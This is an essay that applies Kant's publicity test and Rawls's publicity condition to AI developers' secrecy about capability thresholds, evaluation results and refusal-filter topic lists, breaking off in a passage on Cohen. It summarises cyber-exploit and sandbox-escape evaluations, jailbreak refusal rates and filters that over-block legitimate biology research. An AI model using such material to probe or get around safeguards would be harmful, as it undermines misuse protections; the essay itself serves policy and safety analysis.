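# The publicity condition of legitimacy and the secrecy of dangerous-capability thresholds in AI

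## What can be kept secret: thresholds, test results and refusal triggers

Under the publicity condition in political and legal philosophy, a rule can be legitimate only if the people it governs know it or could know it. Immanuel Kant asked whether the principle behind an action could survive being announced. John Rawls went further, requiring that people know the rules and know that others know them. The condition is usually used to criticize secret laws and secret courts. A newer target is secrecy at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These companies publish rules against using their systems to cause mass harm, but they withhold some of what the systems can do and much of the detail about exactly where they refuse, because that information could help someone cause such harm.

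A rule is legitimate when whoever makes and enforces it has the right to do so, which gives the people under it a reason to comply beyond fear of the penalty. Legitimacy doesn't depend on whether the rule is sensible. A town council has the authority to set a speed limit and a stranger doesn't, even if the council's limit is foolish and the stranger's is sensible.

### How developers test for dangerous abilities

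A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), or SB 53, defines it as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Training on that scale produces abilities that nobody specified beforehand, so developers have to test a model to find out what it can do.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes experiments of this kind. The company ran GPT-6 Astra, then its unreleased flagship, on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built an internal test set from 20 more recent serious flaws. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this set, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment,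 the model attacked a hardened web browser and built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

Biological tests have to be more indirect, because developers can't let a volunteer make a weapon to test the model's advice. Instead, they use exercises that stand in for parts of the task, some with human participants and some automated.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will apply stronger safeguards or hold a model back, so it links test results to a decision. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that if a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of the safeguards should have to reach a required level too, and the developer should pause if the safeguards cannot reach it.

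In practice, the thresholds are mostly written in prose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains two for chemical and biological weapons, which the company's reports call CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model meets CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whose scarcity is now the main barrier. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, the harm would be on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

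### How a model comes to refuse

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests by rewarding it when it does. Testers then try to get past the refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. No one can read the trigger for such a refusal directly from the model. The developer knows what it trained the model on, but it has to try requests to learn which ones the model refuses, much as an outsider would.

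Developers also put separate filters around the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes these as smaller automated AI systems that detect a restricted biology task or a harmful output. When a filter detects either on Claude Fable 5, the request passes to Claude Opus 5, which has less biological ability and is therefore less useful to a malicious user. At Fable 5's launch the substitute was an older model, Opus 4.8, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that users are notified of the switch. A filter is closer to a rule that the developer could publish, because somebody had to decide what it should catch.

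The same model can also refuse one person and help another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as a single model with different safeguards, with Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted people and organisations. OpenAI also tightens restrictions for accounts that it assesses as higher risk, for which Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests. In the Astra announcement, OpenAI disclosed that these stricter limits exist, but not what they are or the grounds for applying them to an account.

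### Two announcements from September 2026

Developers do disclose some information about dangerous capabilities. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a cyber threshold that no earlier OpenAI model had met. The company had come to that view only the night before, and said it was disclosing it to be transparent with the public and the security community. On 1 September it named Astra the first model at that level, and two days later it released the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the Critical finding first among the things to know about the launch.

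OpenAI published the verdict, many of the scores and the definition of Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI did not publish the attacks. It announced that Astra had stumbled on two unknown flaws during testing, and reported the details to the software's maintainers.

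Anthropic's announcement was quieter because the news was partly negative. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, that it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The model's test results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic therefore released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. "Treats as" is cautious wording, since a developer can apply a threshold's safeguards without having proved that the model crosses it.

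So the phrase "secret thresholds" is misleading for these two companies. The thresholds are on their websites. Most of the secrecy lies further down.

### One rule and five things to withhold

Suppose a developer forbids its users to seek help with making pathogens more dangerous. It sets a threshold, which the model crosses if it gives significant help with this to novices, meaning people without laboratory training. In a test, some novices work through an exercise with the model and others without it, and those with the model do markedly better. The developer therefore adds a filter that blocks requests touching any topic on a list, which it does not publish. One user is a vaccine researcher whose ordinary question happens to touch a listed topic, and another wants to cause an epidemic.

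The general policy is the prohibition itself. If the developer publishes it, researchers learn what the company forbids, and attackers learn nothing they could not have guessed. There is therefore no security reason to hide it, and a user who did not know of the prohibition could hardly be said to have broken it.

The public and the developer's competitors would learn from a threshold's definition at what point the company has promised to act. An attacker would gain little, because describing a dangerous level of help does not provide that help. Outsiders could also notice when a company changes its threshold, as Anthropic has. Its novel-weapons threshold once covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. As The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported, the test is now whether AI can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise,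 and Anthropic concedes in its own risk report that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift without meeting the new definition. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to the record of it on the website ConductAtlas, *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls it a narrowing that leaves out every route to a weapon other than replacing the expert. The blogger's description of the wording seems more accurate, since a model can help a great deal without replacing anyone. Outsiders can debate this only because both versions were public.

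A published definition can still be too vague to hold anyone to. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and the frameworks often used words like "severe" where they needed a measurable condition. Anthropic, for one, has since rewritten its policy, but it still says in the current version that it cannot give highly specific advance detail on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the invented case, the public might read "significant help to novices" without knowing what score would count.

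The effects of publishing test results depend on how much is published. Publishing only the verdict lets the public ask whether the promised safeguards are in place, but it also lets an attacker know whether the model is worth his time. Publishing scores and methods lets other experts check the verdict. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, for instance, used public evidence to examine Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. It pointed out that the finding depends heavily on labour-intensive human evaluations, and that the newest automated test it could find dated from May 2026. Publishing the test questions and the model's answers would spoil the test for later models, which might be trained on them, and in the pathogen case the best answers would be the information the rule exists to keep from people.

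Some of this information can go to a few outsiders instead of the public. METR evaluates frontier models, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of an Anthropic risk report with five passages that the public version lacks. METR tried to mark where nonpublic evidence had shaped its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on those points, but that is better than having to trust Anthropic alone.

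The refusal triggers, which in the example are the topic list, are the hardest item. With the list, the researcher would know whether her project will run into the filter, could plan around it or apply for an exemption, and could argue that a topic does not belong on the list. The attacker would know which words to avoid and, worse, might learn what to study, because experts chose these topics as the ones most worth blocking. No edit to the list would help honest users without also helping dishonest ones.

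The researcher's interest here is substantial. In August 2026 Anthropic reduced the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to cut false positives, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company itself had decided that a great many of its blocks were unnecessary. Virology and toxicology stayed restricted, which is public knowledge because developers name the broad fields, though not where the line falls within them. Developers also offer verified users a way around the blocks. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) mentions a verification programme for life-science organisations whose research the safeguards impede. Such a programme helps the researcher in the example if she knows that the filter stopped her. But every refusal notice reveals a little of the list, and a patient attacker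 with several accounts can collect notices too.

The last category is the known weaknesses of the safeguards, meaning the phrasings and tricks that still get past the model or its filter. An attacker could use these immediately, and a researcher doesn't need them to obey the rule. The public has an interest in how well the safeguards work, but a summary can meet most of that interest, and developers do provide summaries. OpenAI's 91.5% implies that about one request in twelve in that test set got past the model's own refusals, before any filter was applied, and OpenAI published the rate without the requests. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5. For Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported an outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that works on all types of blocked requests. These are the companies'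 own figures, and a reader who doubts them cannot rerun the tests without the material that the companies are right to withhold.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The dispute comes from three claims, each of which looks reasonable alone.

1. Rules that bind people must be knowable by them.
2. Misuse rules, such as the ban on help with pathogens, bind people and need legitimacy.
3. Some misuse rules work only if part of their content is hidden.

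The first two claims imply that the researcher is entitled to know the rule that stopped her, but the third implies that the rule stops working if she can know all of it. A developer that wants a rule to be both legitimate and effective has to give up or amend one of the claims.

The second is harder to drop than it may look, even if a company's terms of use are seen as a contract that customers can refuse by going elsewhere. A researcher who goes elsewhere will meet another developer's filters, and she may have agreed to nothing more specific than "no misuse". The state is also involved, since SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing their thresholds and mitigations and then comply with it. This gives a company's own definitions some of the force of law. People who never accepted the terms also have a stake, because an epidemic would not be confined to customers.

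Whether there is a conflict depends on what "knowable" means in the first claim. If it means knowable in every detail, there is one, and the topic list fails the publicity condition. If it means knowable in outline, the pathogen rule already passes, since anyone can read the prohibition, but so would almost any secret rule with a public title. A useful version of the condition has to require more than an outline but less than every detail.

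The third claim is partly empirical. It does not apply to the prohibition or the definition of the threshold, which developers already publish without apparent harm to the safeguards. It is strongest for the weaknesses, but a list of ways to defeat a filter is not naturally part of what the filter's rule requires of anyone. That leaves the more dangerous test material and, above all, the topic list. Even there, someone could deny the claim by arguing that a good enough filter would work even if its list were public, or that the list is only a tool for enforcing the rule and not part of it. The researcher, whose work has stopped because of an entry she cannot see, has some reason to dispute the second argument.

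## Kant's test: could the rule be announced without defeating itself?

The vaccine researcher whose question runs into a hidden topic list has reason to ask whether such a rule can be legitimate. Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), an essay on how states could end war, gives a test for this in its second appendix. In Jonathan Bennett's English version (2010), the principle is that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim is inconsistent with publicity. Applying the test does not require anyone to publish anything.

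A maxim is the principle on which somebody acts. Novak (2025), in *Kant's principle of publicity, global governance, and international negotiations*, contrasts maxims, which are subjective, with objective principles such as laws. A full statement of a maxim includes the action, the circumstances and the purpose, as in "When a guest looks rich, I will charge him double, to make more money." An innkeeper with this maxim fails Kant's test because announcing it would defeat its purpose, since rich guests would stay elsewhere or dress to look poorer. Keeping his accounts private would not make him fail.

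Kant gives three marks of a maxim that fails the test. The person who holds it cannot announce it without defeating his own purpose, which makes it self-frustrating. He must keep it secret if it is to succeed, and he cannot publicly admit to it without arousing universal opposition. Kant treats the three marks as if they always occurred together, and he says everyone would resist the maxim because it threatens everyone with injustice. Much of the later trouble with the test comes from maxims that have only some of the marks.

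The test can show that a maxim is unjust but not that it is just, since a person with enough power has no need to hide his plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that this makes the test weaker than Kant's categorical imperative, which asks whether one could will one's maxim as a law for everybody. An action is permissible if and only if its maxim passes the categorical imperative.

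The test is also hypothetical, in that one imagines the announcement and works out what would follow. Both the encyclopedia and Novak follow the scholar K. R. Davis in reading the audience as an ideal public of rational people who look to the general interest. Novak also cites Simone Chambers's observation that, oddly, a person can carry out this test of publicity alone and in private. A developer's board could apply it to the topic list in a closed meeting and never tell the researcher that it had.

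### Rebellion and annexation

Kant first applies the principle to rebellion against a tyrant. He grants that the tyrant has violated the people's rights and that deposing him does him no injustice, but he still thinks rebellion is wrong. Suppose that the people, while founding their state, announced that they would use force against its head under certain conditions. They would be claiming a power over him, and in Kant's view a person subject to such a power is not the head of the state. Without a head there would be no state, so the people would defeat their own purpose in founding one. The maxim of occasional rebellion could therefore work only if kept secret. The ruler, by contrast, can announce that he will execute the ringleaders of every revolt, because his power is irresistible and the announcement does him no harm.

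This argument depends on the premise that a state must have a head whom nobody may resist, which few people would now accept. Wit (1999), in *Kant and the Limits of Civil Obedience*, argues that a head of state cannot have absolute authority without internal inconsistencies. The American Declaration of Independence is also a historical counterexample. It announced a people's right to alter or abolish its government nineteen years before Kant's essay appeared, and the people who announced it still founded a state.

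Kant's annexation example holds up better today. A small state divides the territory of a larger one, which needs continuous territory to survive. Kant asks whether the larger state may absorb the smaller. He answers that if it announced this maxim, the small states would soon unite against it, or other powers would fight it for the smaller state. Announcing the policy would therefore defeat it, which Kant takes as a sign that the policy is wrong.

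Announcing the rebellion maxim defeats it even if nobody responds, because the announcement contradicts the purpose of founding a state, whereas announcing the annexation maxim defeats it only because other people hear it and act on it. A published topic list would fail in the second way, since it does no harm until an attacker reads it. So it matters who reacts to an announcement and whether they have any right to.

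Near the end of the appendix Kant adds an affirmative principle. Any maxim that needs publicity to achieve its aim agrees with both right and politics. He reasons that such a maxim can succeed only if the public trusts it, and the public will trust it only if it serves their own ends. A developer's promise to hold back a model at a certain capability threshold looks like a maxim of this kind, since it can reassure people only if they have heard it. But the principle seems too generous. A kidnapper's ransom demand also needs to reach its audience, and it doesn't agree with right. Kant postponed discussing the principle, and according to Novak he never returned to it.

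### Police raids, despots and the wording of a maxim

Suppose the police plan to raid the local mafia next Tuesday. If they announced the date, the mafia would avoid the raid, so the maxim is self-frustrating. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar example to argue that even an ideal public would have no reason to think the raid unjust. The raid has two of Kant's marks, since the police must keep it secret and would ruin it by announcing it. It lacks the remaining mark, general opposition, because hardly anyone except the mafia would object.

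A defender of Kant can reply that the date does not belong in the maxim. A government can announce that "the police will sometimes search suspects' premises without warning," and a mafioso who reads this still does not know when they will come. The reply works only because the defender was free to choose how generally to state the maxim, and Kant gives no rule for choosing. A maxim is more likely to defeat itself the more specifically it is worded, and almost any maxim passes if the wording is vague enough. The encyclopedia, drawing on the legal philosopher David Luban, describes the choice of how generally to state the maxim as one of two large questions that the test leaves open.

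Luban's example of the courts shows that whether a maxim passes Kant's test may depend on how generally it is worded. In the example, the judges' true goal is peace, but they let people believe it is justice, because people accept decisions more readily if they think them just. Announcing this maxim would defeat it. The maxim can also be stated more generally: officials may pursue one legitimate goal by letting people think that they are pursuing another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that an official could publish this version without frustrating it. That is doubtful, because a litigant who had read it would have good reason to wonder about the courts' true goal. Even if the general version passes, that does not make the judges' deception more acceptable.

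One partial remedy is to test the maxims people actually act on. A maxim is by definition the agent's own principle, so an agent can't swap it for a vaguer one that sounds better. The police act on a policy of surprise searches, and that policy would be the same if they moved the raid to Wednesday. The judges, by contrast, are deceiving litigants about what courts do, and a general remark about legitimate goals leaves out the part a litigant would object to. This remedy won't settle every case, since people often act on a broad principle and a narrow one at once, but it does exclude wordings invented afterwards to pass the test.

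Kant admits that a sufficiently strong ruler can publish unjust maxims, and he can reply that passing the test was never supposed to prove a maxim just. But power also affects which maxims fail. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a large state that knows nobody will intervene could publish even the annexation maxim, Kant's own example of one that fails. Whether the test shows that maxim to be unjust would then depend on the strength of the state's neighbours.

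Kant has two defences. First, he says himself that the criterion resolves international conflicts only where states have joined together to keep the peace, and in such a union no state could count on the others to stand aside. Second, he could appeal to the ideal public, whose members would condemn the annexation whether or not they could stop it. This gives better verdicts, but it no longer shows that announcing the plan would defeat it, because ideal judges only disapprove and do not form alliances or fight over territory. Kant would also have to explain what they disapprove of.

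A developer with few competitors is in a mild version of the despot's position. It can announce an unreasonable block and keep most of its customers, because they would find similar filters elsewhere. Its ability to announce the block is then poor evidence that the block is fair.

### Whose resistance counts

Luban proposed a repair to Kant's test in *The Publicity Principle* (1996), a chapter in Robert Goodin's edited volume. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, the frustration of a maxim is a sign of injustice only if its cause rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. If people would reject a doctrine merely because they prefer simple or undemanding ones, we learn little from their resistance about whether the doctrine is just.

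The repair easily accounts for the raid. Mafiosi who leave town to escape arrest have no justification for frustrating the police, so the need to keep the raid secret does not count against the police. Small states that unite against annexation are defending themselves, so their resistance counts against the plan to annex them. The repair is less helpful with rebellion because, in Kant's account, the plan fails without anyone resisting it.

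The repaired test also improves on Kant's treatment of one of his lesser-known examples. Several weak states, afraid of a neighbour that is growing stronger, plan to attack it together before it has harmed them. Kant condemns their maxim because the neighbour, once warned, would simply strike first. Luban asks whether that first strike would be justified. If the neighbour was peaceful, it would be defending itself, and the weak states' plan fails the repaired test. If it was already preparing to conquer them, striking first would only be a further wrong, and their need for secrecy doesn't show that their plan is wrong. Kant's original test condemns the plan in both cases, which seems a mistake.

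Kant thought his principle was as certain as an axiom and easy to apply. After the repair, however, anyone who applies it must already know whose resistance is justified, which is a large part of what the test was supposed to reveal. The test can therefore no longer independently prove injustice. It is still useful, because anyone who applies it has to work out who would resist the announcement, by what means and for what reasons.

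### Sidgwick's defence of hidden morality

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century English utilitarian, rejected the idea behind the test. For a utilitarian, the right action is the one that produces the most happiness, and sometimes an action does so only if few people hear of it. Sidgwick concluded in *The Methods of Ethics* that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and right to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another.

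Sidgwick contrasts celibacy with lying. It would be a disaster if everyone were celibate, and also if everyone lied. Society can still announce that celibacy is permissible, because the announcement won't weaken the desire to marry. But it can't safely announce that lying is permissible, because the general feeling against lying depends on the belief that lying is wrong. So if some lies increase happiness, a utilitarian has a reason not to publicize that fact. Sidgwick thought such cases were rare, and he expected the difficulty to disappear in a community of enlightened utilitarians.

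Sidgwick also argued that the doctrine that secrecy can make an act right should itself stay fairly secret, because the public would trust common morality less if it learned that an "enlightened few" accept secret exceptions to it. This is meta-secrecy, which means hiding the fact that something is secret or the principle on which it is kept secret. Sidgwick called his conclusions paradoxical but did not withdraw them. Kant infers that rebellion is wrong because nobody could announce it in advance. Sidgwick instead observes that people commonly think rebellion is sometimes necessary, but also think that rulers should always resist it and punish its leaders when it fails, so it may be best for a rebel to act and for everyone else to condemn him.

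Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. The phrase suggests a small class of administrators who rule by a morality they do not share with the governed. In *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, Cholbi (2021) finds that a utilitarian can answer most of the usual charges against such a theory. One charge is that the theory permits deception, but for a utilitarian deception is wrong only when its results are bad. Another is that it unfairly judges people by standards hidden from them, but it need not recommend blaming people who follow the ordinary rules in good faith. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick outright in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, though Brad Hooker's reply, *Publicity in morality*, notes that even they accept strong reasons to avoid esoteric morality in most circumstances.

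The objection that Cholbi himself defends is harder for Sidgwick to answer. Under every moral theory, some people receive benefits and others bear burdens. Justifying that distribution requires knowing how heavy the burdens are, and the people who bear them are especially well placed to judge this. If the theory is kept secret from those people, its supporters lose evidence they need. Cholbi is writing about moral theories, but the point also applies to software filters. A developer that wants to know how heavy a burden its biology blocks impose has to hear from biologists, who can only describe the blocks they know about.

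The developer's reason for secrecy differs from Sidgwick's. Sidgwick worried that ordinary people would misunderstand a complicated morality or grow lax under it. The developer expects most people to understand its list but fears the few who would use it. It can tell the researcher this without insulting her. So the topic list seems closer to the police raid than to Government House, unless the developer also hides the fact that it has a list.

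### Refusing to confirm or deny

Freedom-of-information law includes a practice that comes close to meta-secrecy and can still pass Kant's test. A public authority that refuses to release a document must normally give the citizen a reason, but sometimes the reason would reveal the contents. When even admitting that the document exists would reveal them, American law lets the authority refuse to confirm or deny its existence, which is known as a Glomar response.

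Such a reply protects a secret only if the authority also gives it when there is nothing to hide. If officials said "no such document" whenever that was true, a citizen could infer from any other answer that the document existed. The authority therefore has to follow a general policy, which it can announce without revealing anything about a particular document. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says roughly that, under such a policy, an authority that may legitimately withhold a document may also keep silent about its grounds or the document's existence where disclosing them would defeat the purpose of withholding it.

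The entry finds no reason for an ideal public to reject this policy, provided the public can discuss the legitimate grounds for withholding and procedural checks are in place. It concedes that a Glomar response involves some meta-secrecy. But the government does not deny that it sometimes acts on secret grounds, whereas Sidgwick's enlightened few would have to. A citizen who receives the reply does not know whether a document exists, but she knows that officials have refused to tell her and can challenge the refusal.

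### Three maxims about a topic list

The developer in the pathogen example blocks requests on certain topics and does not publish the list. A more secretive developer would also conceal that the list exists. Kant's test gives different results for these two maxims.

The maxim "block these topics" defeats itself if "these topics" means the entries themselves, because announcing it would mean publishing the list, which would help attackers get around the filter. A developer can announce the more general maxim "block requests on topics that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous" without harm. The general wording is also honest, because if the science changed, the developer would add or drop entries while keeping the same policy.

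But the comparison with the raid is imperfect. Everyone learns the date of a raid when it happens, and anyone whose door the police broke down by mistake knows whom to complain about. The researcher may never learn which entry stopped her, and it may go on stopping her for years. The entry is the part of the policy that applies to her, so for her it is more than a detail of how the developer carries the policy out.

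The maxim "keep the topic list unpublished" passes Kant's test as worded. The developer can say that it has a list and won't release it because attackers would use it. An attacker learns little more from this than from his first refused request. A narrower maxim, such as "do not reveal that this particular technique is on the list", would defeat itself if the developer announced it. The developer can avoid this problem with a Glomar response, giving the same answer about every technique, whether or not it is listed. The test can only rule maxims out, so passing it does not show that the list is fair. A developer could list a topic to spare itself embarrassment and give the same public reason for keeping the list secret.

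The maxim of concealing that any unpublished list exists defeats itself when stated, because a developer that announced "we conceal our unpublished lists" would lead everyone to suspect one. A developer could publish a more general maxim, such as "we may keep silent about any safeguard if describing it would help an attacker", and still protect its safeguards. But its users would then know that there may be hidden lists, which the original maxim was meant to conceal. The general version passes Kant's test because it describes a less secretive practice, close to the Glomar response. A developer that published it but still told users there was no hidden list would not be acting on it. Kant called publishing one thing while privately holding to another "mental reservation", and counted it among the tricks of a false politics.

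Concealing a filter has a real but probably small security advantage. An attacker who doesn't know that the filter exists won't try to evade it, and the developer may catch him. But the secret is unlikely to last beyond the attacker's first few refusals, and a developer that announces "we monitor for misuse in ways that we do not describe" keeps some of the benefit. Anthropic's notices to Fable 5 users and OpenAI's disclosure of its stricter account limits also show that the leading developers don't conceal all their safeguards.

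Luban's repair changes the verdict on the detailed version of "block these topics" because the verdict now depends on who would frustrate the rule. An attacker who read the list to get around it and cause an epidemic would have no justifiable ground for doing so. His evasion therefore does not count against the developer, just as the mafia's flight does not count against the police. He still has a voice as a member of Kant's ideal public, but there he must reason from the general interest, so he too would want the filter to work.

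The researcher's resistance does count. If she saw the list, she might argue that her topic does not belong on it, and she might be right. Yet this would not defeat the developer's purpose, because removing a mistaken entry leaves the filter just as good at preventing epidemics and obstructs less vaccine research. The case is harder if she rewords her question to get past a block she thinks foolish and shares the wording with colleagues, and an attacker picks it up from them. The filter then fails "in part" because of people with decent reasons, which is all that Luban requires. How often this would happen depends on how many of the blocks are mistakes. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology blocks, it in effect conceded that many of the people it had been stopping had a fair complaint. A developer therefore has a stronger case for keeping the entries secret when its list is more accurate.

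Concealing the list's existence does worse on this count. The researcher doesn't know that a filter stopped her, so she can't apply for an exemption or dispute the entry, and she may conclude that the model is poor at virology or that she asked the question badly. If the developer announced that it treated her this way, she and her colleagues would compare refused requests, demand an explanation and expose the list. Because they would be justified in doing so, the concealment fails the test even after Luban's repair.

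This result has a gap because Kant's test requires only that the developer could announce "keep the topic list unpublished", and a developer can meet that requirement without actually announcing it. It might run the test in private, find that the maxim passes, and say nothing. It would not be lying, and it might answer truthfully if anybody asked, but a researcher who had never heard of the list would be no better off than if the developer had set out to conceal it. Luban, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes on this, thought that officials are most likely to make policies that could withstand publicity when they expect those policies to become public.

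## Rawls's condition: rules that everyone knows and knows that others know

John Rawls, the American philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971), wanted rules to actually be public, whereas Kant had asked only whether they could be. Hooker mentions in *Publicity in morality* that Rawls traced the publicity requirement back through the philosopher Kurt Baier to Kant.

### A public system of rules

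Rawls defines an institution, such as a parliament or a market, as a public system of rules. Each participant knows what he would know if the rules and his part in them had come from an agreement. He also knows that the others know this, that they know he knows it, and so on.

Rawls's comparison with an agreement explains why his definition requires each person to know the rules and to know that others know them. Two people who negotiate a contract both know its terms, and each knows that the other does. Few people agreed to the institutions they live under, but Rawls wants them to know as much about the rules as if they had.

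Suppose the developer in the pathogen example wrote to every biologist in the world about its prohibition and asked each to keep the letter confidential. Every biologist would know the rule, but none would know that her colleagues knew it. If she saw a colleague asking the model how to make a virus spread faster, she could not tell whether he was defying the rule or had never heard of it. Two biologists who both thought the rule too broad would never find out that they agreed. If the developer then put the rule on its website, the biologists would learn nothing new about what it prohibits, but they could discuss it and hold each other and the developer to it. The letters would create what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "general knowledge", and the website would create what it calls "mutual knowledge", which Rawls requires.

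Taken literally, Rawls's definition is hard to satisfy because few people read the policies of the products they use. A more workable reading for a company's rules requires that anyone can easily find them and that everyone knows this.

### Three levels of publicity

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) divides publicity into three levels. They are easiest to see with his principle that economic inequalities are permissible only if they benefit the worst-off members of society.

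At the first level, citizens know and accept the principles of justice, know that others do too, and can see that their institutions satisfy those principles. In the example, they know that the tax system is supposed to favour the worst off.

The second level concerns the general beliefs that support the principles, including beliefs about human nature and how institutions work. Someone who accepts the principle about inequality probably believes that higher pay encourages people to do more useful work. Rawls expects citizens to share such beliefs because they can reach them through common sense and settled science. If a government published the principle but hid the economic research behind it, citizens would know the principle but couldn't judge whether to accept it.

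At the third level, the full justification of the principles, meaning everything a defender would say for them, is available. Not everyone has to know it, since many people do not want to read political philosophy.

Rawls's separate doctrine of public reason, restated in *Public Reason Revisited*, limits the reasons people may offer for using political power to those that other citizens could reasonably accept. A government could violate this doctrine by openly enforcing a rule on purely religious grounds, even if everyone knew the rule.

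### What the condition requires of a rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws several requirements from Rawls's remarks, including that a principle's success must not depend on people being unaware of it or unaware that others know it. Sidgwick's permission to lie fails this requirement because it works only while most people have not heard of it.

The topic list also seems to fail Rawls's requirement, since the filter works partly because attackers don't know the entries. The requirement has no exception like Luban's for people who would misuse the knowledge. But Rawls was writing about principles of justice, and a just legal system can contain many details that work only if they are kept secret, such as the date of a police raid. His requirement applies most clearly to the developer's prohibition and its reasons for listing a topic, neither of which depends on anyone's ignorance.

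A principle must also be determinate, meaning clear enough to tell people what to do, and accessible, meaning that people can get the facts they need to apply it. Rawls used this requirement to argue that principles of justice should govern the distribution of things like income and opportunities instead of happiness, because nobody can measure happiness accurately enough to follow a principle about it.

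The rule "do not seek help with making pathogens more dangerous" is fairly clear, and a vaccine researcher can usually tell whether she is obeying it. She would find this much harder with a rule such as "do not ask about any topic whose danger outweighs its research value", because she knows the research value of her topic but the developer may be withholding the facts about its danger.

Finally, people must be able to verify whether others comply, at least overall. Rawls wanted institutions to be just and everyone to recognize that they are. Visitors can see whether a park is clean without checking that every walker takes his litter home. A developer's promise to hold back a model at a capability threshold is harder to verify, because the public sees the released models but not the tests that could have stopped their release.

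### Three arguments for the condition

One argument for publicity appeals to political autonomy. People have an interest in understanding the constraints on them and being able to endorse the reasons for them. A researcher may tolerate an unexplained block, but she can't endorse it without knowing what it is. The argument supports publishing reasons as well as rules, because someone who knows a rule but not its purpose is little better able to endorse it.

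Critics of public reason, such as the philosophers Joseph Raz and Steven Wall, doubt that this interest is weighty, and their doubt applies here too. Most people would accept not understanding a good deal if it lowered the risk of an epidemic. The argument therefore gives the researcher a claim that the developer must answer, but the danger of publishing the entries may well be a sufficient answer.

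The argument from civic friendship starts from the idea that maintaining just institutions is a good that citizens can enjoy only together. Rawls compares citizens to the members of an orchestra, who take pride in a joint performance. If the players couldn't hear one another, they would lose that good even if they all played well. Similarly, citizens do not enjoy civic friendship if they cannot see that others are doing their part.

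This seems the weakest of the arguments for a filter's publicity. Customers of a software company are not much like an orchestra, and critics think even citizens can form such bonds with less publicity. Still, a researcher who knew that every virologist faced the same blocks, for a reason they all understood, might regard hers as her share of a common effort. If she doesn't know this, she may think the company distrusts her in particular.

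The stability argument is purely practical. People are more likely to support institutions they can see are just, so publicity helps just institutions last. This premise is plausible and applies directly to filters, since researchers who find a block arbitrary are more likely to look for ways around it. But publicity helps only if what people learn is reassuring. Publishing a list with many foolish entries would reduce support for it, and publishing a list with good entries would stop it from working. Stability is therefore a reason to publish whatever would justify confidence in the filter, such as its error rate, but hardly a reason to publish the entries.

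### Cohen's objection: good faith is enough

The philosopher G. A. Cohen denied that principles of justice have to be public in Rawls's sense. He held that a just society needs an egalitarian ethos, under which people consider the worst off when they choose a job. Andrew Williams objected that nobody could check whether a person was following this ethos. To judge whether a doctor may give up medicine for gardening, an observer would have to know which job would help the worst off most and how far she may favour her own interests.

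Cohen replied in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008) that people often accept standards they can't check. A couple may agree that neither should do more than a fair share of the housework. If the husband says his back hurts too much to do the washing-up, his wife can't measure his pain or weigh it exactly against everything she has done that week, but he still has a duty to do his fair share. In Britain during the Second World War, everyone was expected to "do his bit", though nobody could have said exactly how much that was. Cohen concluded that justice requires only a good-faith effort.

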